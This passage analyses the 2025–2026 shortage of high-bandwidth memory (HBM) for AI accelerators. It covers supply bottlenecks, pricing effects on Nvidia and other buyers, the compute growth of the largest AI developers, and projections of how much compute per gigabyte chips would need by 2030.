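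Epoch AI's data gives a rough upper bound on how much the HBM shortage limited accelerator production in late 2025. By then, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using nearly all the world's HBM and 80–85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. With unlimited HBM and all of the remaining packaging capacity, they could have made 18–25 percent more accelerators of the same kind. The real loss was probably smaller because other customers also needed packaging, though TSMC might have expanded faster if more HBM had been available. No similar figures exist yet for late 2026.

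Epoch AI identified HBM and packaging as the main bottlenecks of 2025 by comparing the share of each input that the four companies used. The companies used over 90 percent of both HBM and packaging, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates for the total, and estimated chip numbers mostly from revenue and average prices.

AI companies' use of over 90 percent of HBM is weak evidence of a shortage, because hardly anyone buys HBM except to build AI chips, and the share would be that high even in a glut. Their low share of processor wafers is more informative, because it means they could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. Better evidence of an HBM shortage is that all three suppliers had sold out.

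### Could more money buy more memory?

AI is far from a physical limit on memory. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that the world's DRAM capacity would reach 40 billion GB in 2026, with AI taking nearly 20 percent. (CSIS's figure of 70 percent for data centers presumably includes ordinary server memory.) TrendForce estimated that a gigabyte of HBM needs four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, a little more than other estimates. At that ratio, turning every DRAM wafer into HBM would yield 10 billion GB, enough for almost 35 million Rubin GPUs. Nobody would do this, because it would leave phones, PCs and servers without memory, and AI racks need ordinary DRAM too. But the limit on HBM comes from how makers divide their wafers and how fast they can expand.

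Even a very rich buyer can't do much to increase the total supply of memory in the next year or two. Epoch AI reports that major customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them. Such funding can speed up a fab that would otherwise open in 2028 or later, but it can't get a new fab finished in 2027.

Within that total, who gets the memory depends on price and contracts, and AI companies can usually outbid other industries. At the prices TrendForce expects for 2027, the HBM in a Rubin would cost about 5–10 percent of the $126,000 that Bernstein's estimate implies for each GPU and its share of the rack. Doubling the price of HBM would therefore add about 5–10 percent to that cost, too little to deter a buyer with customers waiting. Phone makers have far less room to absorb the same increase. CSIS reports that in June 2026, US trade associations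 representing carmakers, retailers, medical device makers and others asked the Trump administration to address the shortage.

Higher memory prices do affect AI chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, partly because each chip contained more memory. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72 percent in the quarter to January, down from 74.9 percent the previous quarter. On revenue of $130 billion, that decline would reduce gross profit by about $4–5 billion. Shilov links Nvidia's new pricing for the following fiscal year to rising costs, so the company evidently plans to pass some of them on to customers.

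The largest AI developers can also add computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A shortage that slows growth in the world's total computing power may therefore barely slow the companies that train the most capable models, while startups and universities get less than they otherwise would.

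### Looking toward 2030

In *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects the accelerators that cloud companies design for themselves to need 35 times as much HBM in 2028 as in 2024, with almost five times as much in each chip. That implies about seven times as many chips.

Counterpoint's forecast is for demand, which supply may not meet. A 35-fold increase in four years averages 2.4-fold a year, while TrendForce expects total HBM supply to grow only 1.5- to 1.6-fold in 2027. Custom chips would have to take a larger share of HBM from Nvidia and AMD, unless much of the growth came before 2027. Counterpoint also assumes that HBM3E supply will have stabilized by 2028. It published the forecast in March 2026, five months before TrendForce reported that several cloud companies were considering less HBM per chip.

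If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be 39 times as high in 2030 as in 2026. The table shows, by the same arithmetic, how much more computing speed chip designers would need to get from each gigabyte of HBM.

| Yearly growth in HBM supply | HBM supply in 2030 (2026 = 1) | Computing speed per gigabyte needed (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| 55% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
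| 80% | 10.5 | 3.7 |

By Micron's figures, an accelerator's computing speed triples every two years, so it would rise ninefold by 2030. With memory per chip unchanged, that would be more than enough if HBM supply grew 55 percent a year, but not if it grew 30 percent. If memory per chip doubled, computing speed per gigabyte would rise only 4.5-fold, and HBM supply would have to grow about 72 percent a year.

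The switch from Blackwell to Rubin provides a 3.5-fold gain, enough for more than two years of the 55 percent case. After that, the increase would have to come from later designs such as Feynman, which Kerravala says Nvidia plans for 2028. Chips with so much computing speed per gigabyte would suit training and prefill better than generating text for many users, unless developers keep shrinking the KV cache.

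HBM may not remain the main limit on AI computing power. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and the supply of advanced processor wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and AI chips will take a growing share of the most advanced production lines. Once AI companies use most of those wafers too, they can no longer get many more by outbidding phone makers.
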